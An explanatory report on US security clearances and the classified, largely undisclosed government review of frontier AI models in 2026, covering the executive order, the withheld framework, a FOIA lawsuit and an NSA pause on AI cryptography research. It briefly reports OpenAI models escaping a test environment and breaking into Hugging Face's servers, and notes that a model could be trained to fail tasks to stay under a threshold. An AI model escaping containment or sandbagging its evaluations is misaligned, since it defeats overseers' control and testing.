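# Security clearances and who takes part in judging frontier AI risk

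## What a security clearance is and what it controls

A security clearance is a government's finding that it can trust a person with classified information up to a stated level. Information becomes classified when an authorised official decides that its release could damage national security and marks it accordingly. In the United States these rules have long covered military plans, intelligence and codes. Since June 2026 they have also covered part of the government's assessment of artificial intelligence. The White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) directed agencies to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, mainly their ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. A clearance now partly determines whether a researcher can see the results and what they may say afterwards.

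This example applies real rules to two invented researchers, Rivera and Cole. Both are American citizens, and they are equally good at testing whether an AI model can break into a network. Rivera works for a contractor that helps run tests for the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking and eavesdropping agency. Cole teaches at a university and has no clearance. The NSA tests a new model and an official marks the result Secret. Rivera and Cole want to discuss the result.

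Rivera can read the result because she has a Secret clearance, has signed a nondisclosure agreement and needs the result for her work. She can discuss it with colleagues who meet the same three conditions. She cannot tell Cole the score, or confirm it if he guesses right. If she writes an article on AI and hacking, she has to leave the result out, and she may have to send the draft to the government before publishing it, a duty called prepublication review.

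Cole cannot read any of it, but he has not signed anything either. Once the company releases the model, he can run his own tests, publish all the results and argue that the government has misjudged the danger. If he arrived at the same score as the NSA, Rivera would know but could not say so.

### How information becomes classified

The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the marking rules. Only the President, the Vice President, agency heads and officials with delegated authority may classify something for the first time, and they must be able to identify or describe the damage that a leak would do. They need a reasonable expectation of that damage, not proof. The expected damage determines the level: Confidential for damage to national security, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for "exceptionally grave damage". An official in significant doubt about whether to classify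 something must leave it unclassified, and one in significant doubt about the level must choose the lower one.

The information must also fall under one of eight headings. Two of them easily cover AI testing: scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems relating to it. The government can classify only information that it owns or controls, or that it or someone working for it has produced. The order therefore doesn't cover Cole's privately funded experiments, or a company's tests of its own model so long as the results stay with the company. But a government contractor or grantee who produces something that seems to need classifying must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which then has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

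Anyone who summarises a classified document must carry its marking over, so Rivera's notes on the test become Secret too. Officials may also classify a collection of unclassified items if the collection reveals something that the items do not. A list of harmless-looking test tasks might qualify if together they showed which weaknesses the NSA worries about. Under the order, leaked information is not automatically declassified. An official who cannot settle on an earlier date marks the information for declassification after ten years, which is a very long time for an AI test result, or after up to 25 years if it is sensitive enough.

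The White House order of 2009 forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or inefficiency, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. It also forbids them to classify basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security. These limits are hard to enforce for people without access to the information. The order encourages challenges to improper markings, but only from authorised holders of the information, such as Rivera. Cole can ask for a declassification review and appeal a refusal to a panel of officials from six parts of the government, but he would have to make his case without having seen the document.

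### How a person gets access

A clearance is one of three conditions for access to classified information. The person must be eligible (this is the clearance itself), have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and have a need to know.

People cannot apply for a clearance on their own. For contractors' staff, the process goes through the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA). According to DCSA's *FAQs*, a company with a classified contract must first decide that a particular job requires access, and only then can the person in that job enter the process. A job candidate can enter it early, but only after accepting a written offer. Only the government can grant or refuse the clearance.

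The White House's *Executive Order 12968* (1995) applied the same principle to the whole executive branch. Agencies must keep the number of cleared people to the minimum their work requires. The order defines "employee" broadly to include consultants, contractors and holders of government grants, and it allows eligibility for a single project, so a professor can get a clearance without leaving the university. But an agency or cleared company must first want the professor's help, and experts cannot apply on their own just to check the government's reasoning.

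An investigation follows, and officials judge the results under the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), which the Director of National Intelligence issued as Security Executive Agent. The 13 guidelines cover subjects including allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, money, alcohol, drugs, criminal conduct and the misuse of computers. Officials are supposed to weigh the whole person, good and bad, over a sufficient period of life, but they must resolve any doubt "in favor of the national security", which in practice means against the applicant. Some of what they look for is ordinary in academic life, such as contact with a foreign colleague, which counts as a concern if it creates a heightened risk of pressure or exploitation.

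The 1995 order normally reserves eligibility for US citizens. An agency with compelling reasons may admit foreigners with special expertise to particular projects, but they may see only what the United States would release to their own country. The contractor rules in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, are stricter. They allow limited access only to a non-citizen with rare skills that a contract urgently needs, and only if no cleared or clearable citizen is readily available. This access never extends to Top Secret or intelligence information, so if officials treat an AI assessment as either, a foreign researcher working for a contractor cannot see it under this exception.

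The nondisclosure agreement is the simplest condition to meet and perhaps the most far-reaching. Rivera and Cole differ in what they are free to say because only one of them has signed it. People who are given access also receive training that covers the criminal, civil and administrative penalties for failing to protect what they have read.

A person with a Top Secret clearance may see a Top Secret file only if they also have a need to know, the condition outsiders most often overlook. Under the 1995 order, someone who already holds the information must determine that the person requires it for "a lawful and authorized governmental function". The holder must check this and challenge requests that do not look well-founded. Scholarship and public debate are not governmental functions, so curiosity alone gives a cleared physicist at a weapons laboratory no better claim to the AI results than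 Cole has. Agencies may waive the condition for historical researchers and some former senior officials. In an emergency involving an imminent threat to life or to the country, an agency head may also disclose classified information to people who are not eligible for access.

Under the White House order of 1995, a person refused access because an agency finds them untrustworthy can ordinarily get written reasons, reply to them and appeal to a panel, most of whose members come from outside the security field. There is no appeal if the agency finds that the person no longer needs access, because the order makes that finding conclusive.

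Access to some classified information is restricted further. Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) concerns intelligence sources, methods and analysis, and the government divides it into compartments that each need separate approval. Special access programs similarly restrict access to other secrets. The 2009 order allows a small group of top officials to create such a program where a statute requires it, or where the threat to the information is exceptional and the ordinary rules are not enough. Under the order, the number of people with access should be "reasonably small".

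*ICD 705*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), allows people to store, use or discuss sensitive compartmented information (SCI) only in an accredited facility, known as a SCIF. If the NSA put its AI results in a compartment, Rivera could not take them home or discuss them with a cleared friend at a conference. ODNI's *ICD 703* also requires people with compartmented access to report close and continuing contact with foreign nationals and, in most cases, to get approval before private travel abroad.

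### Facility clearances

An organisation needs its own approval, called a facility clearance, before it can do classified work, and it cannot nominate itself either. Under the eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it. DCSA's *Submitting a Sponsorship Request External* makes the sponsorship request the first step and requires a justification tied to a classified contract. The organisation must exist under US law and be located in the United States or its territories. Its senior manager and security officers must hold clearances, and foreign owners or backers must not have so much influence that giving it access would be against the national interest. It needs a separate approval to keep classified documents on its premises, so an AI company or a university could employ several people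 with clearances and still have nowhere to store a classified test result. A narrower route exists for a single, closely defined contract, if an agency shows a compelling need and formally accepts the risk. A campaign group that wants to scrutinise the government and has no contract with it does not qualify under either route.

### Four barriers that look alike

Any of four barriers may keep someone from learning how an AI model did in a government test, but only one of them, classification, involves security clearances.

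The benchmarking process under Executive Order 14409, which also sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model", is classified. The agencies may share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not define that phrase or exempt those researchers from the ordinary conditions for access. For researchers who don't meet those conditions, officials could write an unclassified version, a practice the 2009 order encourages whenever practicable.

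Other documents are unclassified, but the government still does not publish them. The label "For Official Use Only", for example, is not a security classification, according to DCSA. The distinction matters for AI because the 2026 order describes only the benchmarking as classified, not the voluntary framework under which developers may give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. If officials withhold details of that framework, the public's lack of clearances is not the reason. The natural remedy is a request under the Freedom of Information Act, the US law on access to government records. That may not work, because an agency can classify a document even after someone has requested it, provided the document meets the usual standards and a senior official takes part in or directs the decision.

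Each developer decides who sees its confidential material, including the model, internal test results and training details. The White House order of 2026 makes the government's early access subject to confidentiality, intellectual-property protection and nondisclosure terms. Rivera's clearance gives her no right to any company's files, and a developer could show them to Cole under a contract without asking whether he has a clearance.

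Access to a covered frontier model before its general release depends on selection as a trusted partner. Developers and the government choose the partners together, to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure, and the order does not mention clearances for this selection. Elsewhere it asks officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. A bank's technical staff might therefore use a model every day without being allowed to see the assessment that made it a covered model. Rivera might be able to read the assessment but not use the model.

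### What "taking part" can mean

Security clearances differ in how they affect four activities involved in judging AI risk: seeing the evidence, advising, deciding, and criticising in public. People arguing about who should take part tend to conflate these activities.

Seeing the classified evidence requires a clearance and accepting the conditions attached to it, but advising an agency may not. Cole could tell the NSA how to design a better test, or which published results to distrust, without reading anything classified. He could not tell the agency whether it had interpreted its own results correctly, which may be the advice it most needs. To get that advice, the agency would have to bring him in as a consultant.

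Under the 2026 order, the director of the NSA decides which models count as covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, the head of the government's civilian cybersecurity agency and others as appropriate. Rivera has no vote, and neither do nearly all the other people in the cleared group, meaning the officials, contractors and company staff who may see a given body of classified AI assessments. The order gives the decision to one official, although the phrase "cleared people should judge" may suggest many experts deliberating.

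Anyone can criticise in public without a clearance, and having one makes it harder. Rivera can tell her superiors if she thinks the threshold is too high. She can also challenge the result's classification if she thinks it should never have been secret, and the procedure for doing so must protect her from retribution. But in public she can argue only from the unclassified facts that Cole also has.

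## How US testing of frontier AI became classified

Until June 2026 the US government published some of what it learned from testing AI models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), did this work. The Biden administration had founded the centre as the AI Safety Institute, and in autumn 2026 the government renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

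CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek on 30 September 2025 and one of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026. Senator Budd's office (2026) later credited the centre with showing publicly how leading Chinese models compared with American ones, and with finding significant security vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's. These models are open, so anyone can download and run them. Cole, the university researcher without a clearance, could therefore read the government's findings, test the same model and publish a disagreement.

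CAISI's work with American companies was less visible. It rested on voluntary agreements. Under the oldest, with Anthropic and OpenAI, NIST received major new models before and after their public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. These brought the number of developers to five. The Congressional Research Service noted that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests. So even before June, outsiders depended on what CAISI and the companies chose to release about the strongest closed models.

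The White House was already planning something larger. Axios reported the same week that officials had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans, and that some officials wanted the government to get new models first, without the power to block them.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, and the Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its third section covers the most capable models and is short enough to go through clause by clause.

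The Treasury secretary, the secretary of war (acting through the director of the NSA) and the secretary of homeland security (acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA) had 60 days, until 1 August, to build a testing process and a framework for working with developers. They had to consult the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and the Commerce secretary, who was to act through the director of NIST. The lead thus passed from the Commerce Department, which had been testing models for the government, to the Treasury and two departments with security agencies.

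Clause (a) requires the three officials to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities. A benchmark is a standardised test whose scores can be compared across models. The officials must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. Read strictly, that phrase refers to setting the threshold, but whoever sets the threshold and controls the test largely determines which models cross it.

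The same clause provides the only way for outsiders to see the assessments, directing the officials to share "such assessments with AI developers and researchers as appropriate". The text gives the NSA director the determination about covered models but leaves the sharing to the officials as a group. Budd read the order as letting the director decide when sharing is appropriate, and it may work that way in practice. The order gives outsiders no procedure for requesting assessments, and Cole could not sue the government under it for refusing him, because a later section says the order creates no enforceable right.

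Clause (a) is also narrower than much of the debate about AI risk. It covers cyber capabilities and does not mention biological weapons, chemistry or models that deceive their testers. Officials can classify results on those subjects under the general rules of 2009, but this order does not require a classified process for them.

Clause (b) describes the voluntary framework, which has three parts.

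A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is a covered frontier model. The company can learn something about the secret threshold even from a yes or no. If officials say that one of its models is covered and a slightly weaker one is not, the company knows roughly where the threshold is. A company that never asks, or has only one model, learns much less.

The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model "to other trusted partners". Many press reports describe this as 30 days before public release, which is a different date. Suppose a company plans to give a model to its trusted partners on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 November. The government could get access on 1 September, two months before Cole could use the model. The order does not limit the gap between the partners' access and the public's.

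Developers and officials also choose the trusted partners together, but the order sets no criteria for choosing them, does not limit their number and does not require anyone to publish their names.

Clause (c) rules out reading any of this as authority for a mandatory licence to develop or release a model. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that a voluntary scheme may miss risks if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. It also observed that the order does not define a covered frontier model. The order leaves that definition to the process it made classified.

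### The halt to CAISI's reports

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while agencies put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarized the Journal's report. The sources expected CAISI to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, and told the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the President's AI agenda.

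The reported motive was concern that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. This concern has some merit, because a government report that ranks models by hacking ability helps a hacker choose one. It is a weaker reason for withholding reports like those on DeepSeek, at least where they warn buyers about a product's own security flaws, because buyers need the warning and the product is already available.

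Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected to the halt in a letter on 26 June to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser. He supported the NSA's part in the work and accepted that adversaries might steal or sabotage American technology. But he argued that published findings help later researchers and the companies that build models and benchmarks, and he cited the DeepSeek reports as an example of what publication had achieved. He asked the administration to let CAISI continue alongside the other agencies and, "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published". Other legislators also wrote to the White House about its handling of AI.

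Some work involving the centre has still been published since then. On 28 October Scale AI released DualChem, which FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described as the first benchmark from a research agreement that Scale and the centre had announced in February 2025. Its 600 questions cover chemistry procedures that might produce either a useful material or a dangerous one. The government chose the subject. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which answered correctly about half the time, with the best scoring roughly 67%. Models that recognised a question as potentially dangerous still answered it in most cases. The researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

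DualChem is evidence that CAISI can still contribute to public work on a sensitive subject, but it doesn't show that the June instruction has lapsed. Scale, a private company, published the benchmark and reported the scores, whereas the DeepSeek evaluations were the government's own findings about named models. Some secrecy in AI testing would remain even without classification. Scale keeps the test data from circulating because models can learn the answers to a widely distributed test, after which their scores mean little.

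### Trusted partners before there was a framework

The government began deciding who could use the strongest models before it had finished writing the rules. On 12 June the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, sent Anthropic a directive that led the company to suspend worldwide access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 within ninety minutes. This account comes from Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which the nonprofit filed when it later sued for the framework. Mythos 5 returned first to a limited set of organisations that agencies had designated as trusted partners. The government did not publish the partners' names or the criteria for choosing them. The bureau lifted its controls on both models on 30 June.

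In a similar episode, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to trusted partners at the end of June at the government's request, and officials had to approve each partner's access, according to 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The general release followed on 9 July. These episodes make it hard to take the word "voluntary" quite at face value, because a developer may decline the framework but has seen what the Commerce Department can do under another law.

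Membership in the trusted-partner programme became valuable because a company with early access to a model that finds software flaws can repair its own systems before other people get the model. Competitors outside the programme can't do this, and there are no published criteria for joining. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* suggested that membership might be one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America.

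### The August framework

On 3 August a White House official said the framework had been complete by the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and the official said the administration was talking to "many more" companies. Asked about the contents, the official said that just because things were unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

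The next day officials presented the framework to invited companies in Washington. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller companies among those present. The Yicai report put the total at more than ten and included Google. Even the large laboratories had not seen the final details before that day, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. The companies could not take the document away. The White House did not let people scan or photograph it, so the companies have been working largely from memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September.

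Uninvited companies, outside researchers and allied governments did not see the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that officials would give details only to participating companies, and that it was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner. The European Union declined to comment and Britain did not respond. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) reported that open-source developers were also largely missing from the preview, and described a coalition of left and right calling for the framework's publication.

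What the public knows about the framework comes from people who attended the meetings or heard about them. In Axios' *Scoop* (4 August 2026), they described a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities that poses national security risks. The framework does not cover open models. During the review period, the government would keep a model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log their access in detail. Officials from several offices would review it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to release rather than early versions.

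The participants found no clear definition of "state of the art" or of a national security risk. One told Axios in September that the government was in effect saying to industry, "you know what I mean". The classified threshold may be more precise, but a company that had read only the framework would not know whether its next model was covered. The framework also lacked a process for companies to report publicly on incidents that their models cause before release. That gap mattered because in July OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

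Policy analysts and smaller laboratories criticised the secrecy for different reasons. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy institute, called the decision "baffling" and objected to governing such an important technology through secret, voluntary rules. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, told Semafor that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime" in secret. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that smaller laboratories worried customers might come to prefer closed models that seemed to have government approval.

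Another objection was that companies that had not been briefed might stay out of the review because they did not know what they would be joining, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. This is a serious defect in a voluntary scheme, since the government can examine only the models that developers bring to it. Officials had told companies to expect a public event about the framework later in August, but the White House had not published the document by 10 September, CBS News reported.

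### What a clearance would not have changed

Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that in August the benchmarks and thresholds were classified, while the framework was neither classified nor public.

Part of the exclusion therefore came from officials' decision not to publish the framework, rather than from security clearances. Getting a Top Secret clearance on 3 August would not have helped Cole read it, and Rivera, the contractor who already had a clearance, had no claim to it either. The people who read it were employees of invited companies. Officials could have given everyone else access the same afternoon by publishing it.

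Keeping the framework private matters to the argument over who should judge AI risk, because the usual defence of classification does not justify it. Someone who believes that a table of hacking scores would help attackers could still want to know how a company applies for a review, which offices carry it out and how they choose trusted partners. Some passages might deserve protection, such as the arrangements for storing an unreleased model, but that would justify blacking out only those passages. The White House did not respond when Semafor asked why it was keeping the framework private.

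### The Protect Democracy suit

On 7 August, Protect Democracy sent requests under the Freedom of Information Act to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Bureau of Industry and Security and the Treasury. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) asked first for the complete text of the framework. It also asked who was taking part, on what terms and under what legal authority, and requested the records within 20 business days. Other questions concerned GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the White House had launched in July under another section of the order.

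Protect Democracy sued on 1 September. To avoid a dispute over classified material, it stated in the complaint that it was not seeking the benchmarks or the thresholds. It argued that the framework was unclassified, citing the order's wording and the official's August remark. Its *Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), filed the same day, asked the court to order faster processing. Protect Democracy argued that developers were releasing new models every few weeks or months, so an answer on the normal timetable would describe decisions that were already over.

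The complaint also drew a comparison with the response to the Hugging Face break-in. Within about six weeks of the incident, OpenAI had published a 37-page technical report, and two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, had published their own analysis of some 1,300 agent transcripts. Meanwhile, people trying to prevent another such incident could not find out whether the government's review tested for that kind of failure. The comparison is fair up to a point, but OpenAI was explaining an attack that had already happened, while officials reviewing an unreleased model may be looking at weaknesses that nobody has yet exploited.

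The first records arrived quickly, in mid-September, when the Office of Science and Technology Policy produced 132 pages with nearly all the substance blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, could learn from them only that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions. Protect Democracy's lead counsel told Marcus that she expected to agree very soon with the government on a schedule for releasing records.

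The two sides reached an agreement that month, and in a joint report to the court on 15 September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories: the text of the framework, the GOLD EAGLE terms given to AI companies, documents identifying the trusted partners, and records of the legal authority for both programmes. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director refused the entire request on behalf of all four defendants. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite the September agreement. However, agreeing which records to process does not normally mean giving up the right to withhold them, so the government may have technically complied with the agreement.

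Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) set out the government's grounds for withholding the records, based on its letter and its Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld document without revealing the contents. The 30 records totaled 60 pages, and the government maintained that it could not reasonably separate out any part for release.

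One record is the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July, which the government withheld under three of the Act's exemptions. Exemption 1 protects national security information. Exemption 3 protects information that another statute keeps confidential, here the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies that share information about cyber threats. Exemption 5 covers privileged communications within the government, and the letter cited the privileges for presidential communications, internal deliberation and legal advice.

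Another 28 records, totalling 46 pages, are messages telling AI laboratories which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model. Twenty-seven are emails and one is a letter from the Commerce Department. The government again cited Exemptions 1 and 3, and also Exemption 4, which protects confidential commercial information. It said the partners came from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted for national security purposes. The earliest message is dated 25 June, five weeks before the framework, which fits the account that partners were chosen before the rules were written.

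The last record is a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security from 24 May, with discussion between the cyber director's office and government lawyers. The government identified only this record as covering the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE, and withheld it as privileged under Exemption 5. The index lists no document setting out GOLD EAGLE's terms.

The most important part of the refusal is its use of Exemption 1 for the framework. That exemption applies to information that officials have properly classified under an executive order, yet in August a White House official had described the framework as unclassified. The official may have been speaking imprecisely, or officials may have classified the document after the request arrived, as the 2009 rules allow. It is also possible that only a few passages are classified and the other exemptions cover the rest.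 The letter's warning of "grave damage to national security" does not settle the matter, because it does not exactly match the standard wording for any of the three classification levels.

If the framework is now classified, people would need a clearance to read the rules, which they did not in August. Employees of more than ten companies would still know the contents of a document that the government could no longer show to anyone without a clearance. Protect Democracy, which had limited its case to unclassified records, would have to argue about classification too. A judge can read the withheld pages in private and decide whether the exemptions apply, though courts usually give officials considerable latitude on national security. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the government's grounds by 6 November.

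### Who can see what

The table shows access to each item after the October refusal. It lists the results of the classified benchmark separately from those of CAISSI's own tests.

| Item | Status | Who can see it | What everyone else has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark for cyber capabilities | Classified | Cleared officials and contractors who need it for their work | The order's one-sentence description |
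| Threshold for a covered frontier model | Classified, according to press reports | The NSA director and others in the cleared group; Axios reported sharing with developers and researchers "as appropriate" | Participants' vague accounts of what counts as covered |
| Model results from the classified benchmark | Classified | The cleared group; developers and researchers "as appropriate" | Their own tests, once a model is on general release |
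| Model results from CAISSI's own tests | Not automatically classified; public reports reportedly paused since June | CAISSI and the agencies it works with | The older DeepSeek reports; Scale's scores on DualChem |
| Voluntary framework | Described as unclassified in August; withheld since October partly on national security grounds | Officials; invited companies saw it on 4 August but could not copy it | Press accounts from people who attended or were briefed |
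| List of trusted partners | Withheld on national security and commercial grounds | Officials; AI laboratories that received messages naming partners | No official list and no published criteria |

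## The case for leaving the judgment to cleared people

Few officials have defended the classified system at length. The case for it comes mostly from passing remarks, the conduct of AI companies, and writers who take the government's side. Its core is that nobody can judge a dangerous model well without the full evidence, and that some of this evidence is also dangerous, so only people the government has investigated should have it.

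### Five practical arguments

Attackers can use a detailed test result as instructions. To show that a model can break into a hospital's network, testers have to record which system it attacked, which weakness it used and how it got past the defences. Until every hospital with that weakness has fixed it, an attacker can use the record to break into one that hasn't. Knodel (2026) argues in *How to Respond Not if but When* that responsible communication about encryption sometimes means waiting, and the same reasoning applies to hacking tests.

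Published tests also lose their value once models train on them, which is why Scale held back its DualChem questions. Suppose a model can solve 40 of 100 hacking tasks, and its successor has memorised the answers to another 30. The successor scores 70 without being any better at hacking, and officials no longer know how well it would hack an unfamiliar network. A developer that knew the exact tasks and the score that makes a model covered could also cheat by training its model to fail a few tasks, to keep it below that score.

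Some assessments draw on intelligence sources. A sensible threshold for a model's hacking ability depends partly on what foreign hackers can already do, since a model that only matches them gives them little. The NSA may know what they can do from an intercepted message or an informant. If the agency published a threshold with its reasoning, a foreign intelligence service might work out that someone had been spying.

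Developers may share more when officials limit disclosure. A company knows things about its unreleased models that a government tester could not discover in 30 days, and under a voluntary scheme it chooses what to share. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The talks began in the summer and stayed secret for months. The companies would probably have been less open if the government had published each briefing.

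The NSA also has technical skill that other agencies lack. VandeHei calls it the only federal agency with the expertise and staff to probe the top models for dangerous abilities and to handle an encryption emergency. This is a reporter's judgment, but the agency's history partly supports it. In the 1970s IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher that banks used for decades. Its designers built it to resist a powerful attack, now called differential cryptanalysis, which the NSA also knew about. After discussions with the agency, they kept the attack secret. Academic cryptographers did not publish it until around 1990, when they found that the standard resisted it unusually well.

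The NSA also persuaded IBM that a shorter key would be enough for the same cipher, and by 1998 a machine costing less than $250,000 could find such a key in under three days. The agency protects American communications and breaks other people's, and these jobs conflict. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, complaining that you never know "whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots".

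### The democratic argument

Supporters of judgment by cleared people point out that the cleared officials are the ones with a connection to an election, which is a good reply to the common criticism that such judgment is undemocratic. The President nominates the director of the NSA, and the Senate votes on the nominee. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, oversees the intelligence agencies, and President Trump chose him to lead the administration's AI task force. Nobody elected the board of OpenAI, Cole, or the staff of a campaign group. Voters already leave submarine patrols and undercover police work to officials whose methods they never see, and most don't feel cheated.

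So secrecy about particular facts is compatible with democracy. But the argument assumes that elected leaders, and eventually voters, can tell whether the officials have done well. VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and that its reasons for keeping this stricter regulation out of public view are not entirely clear. Voters cannot reward or punish a decision they have never heard of. Forecasting research has some evidence on a separate question, whether secret information makes people better judges at all.

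### The pause on cryptography research

The most detailed current case concerns encryption. Encryption protects payments, private messages and state secrets because an eavesdropper would have to solve a mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve quickly. One such problem is finding two large prime numbers given only their product. Nobody has proved that this problem is hard, so someone could find a faster method at any time.

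According to VandeHei, the AI companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could if they used enough computing power. That alarmed the NSA, and the administration asked the companies to pause. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

On 6 December 2026, Reuters cited two anonymous sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request (carried in Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). One source said that Anthropic had been in a holding pattern since October. Google's research had practically stopped in November. VandeHei wrote the same day that it was unclear whether all the companies had complied. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the New York Times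 had already reported that the NSA wanted a small team at each company to do any further work in close coordination with the agency.

The government had first spoken publicly on 2 December, when the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the agencies added that the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". But in its own notice the same day, the NSA called them "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026) noted that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. Both could be true if the danger is serious but some way off, though readers had no way to check.

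Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) then said in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses had always existed, were not an immediate threat to the public, and did not affect the government's standards for post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies had promptly told the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and were not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They were also strengthening safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used encryption.

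The companies did not mention a pause or name any affected algorithm in the statement. They warned that "American labs are not the only research labs" and said they would move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

### The proposed clearance rule

A day later Reuters reported that the NSA was considering going further. People in the AI industry might need a government clearance for sensitive cryptography work, and the agency might get a first look at any significant finding in AI-backed code-breaking. It was also considering steps to limit how far commercial users could search with AI for weaknesses in encryption.

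The NSA had shared the proposals with AI companies. Reuters could not determine whether the government meant them as formal requirements, how it would impose them, which agency would police them or how widely they would apply. It also could not learn how the NSA would enforce a clearance requirement, which the government has rarely used to restrict theoretical science. The NSA, Anthropic and Google did not respond to its questions. Reuters's reporting supports calling the plan a set of proposals, a weaker description than "directive", the term used in Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat* (2026), which also warned that academics could lose AI tools for encryption research.

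The 2009 executive order on classification does not cover a proof that an Anthropic model finds on the company's own computers and at its own expense. The legal basis for restricting such a proof is therefore unclear. The government would need a contract with Anthropic, a new law, or some existing power such as export control.

A clearance rule would fall hardest on people who are not American citizens. One of Reuters's sources said that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it. AI companies employ such experts all over the world, and would have to seek exemptions or keep key research for American staff. Cole is a citizen, but as a university lecturer without a sponsor, he could not get a clearance either. If the limits on commercial users took effect, the model he uses might also refuse to help him test a cipher.

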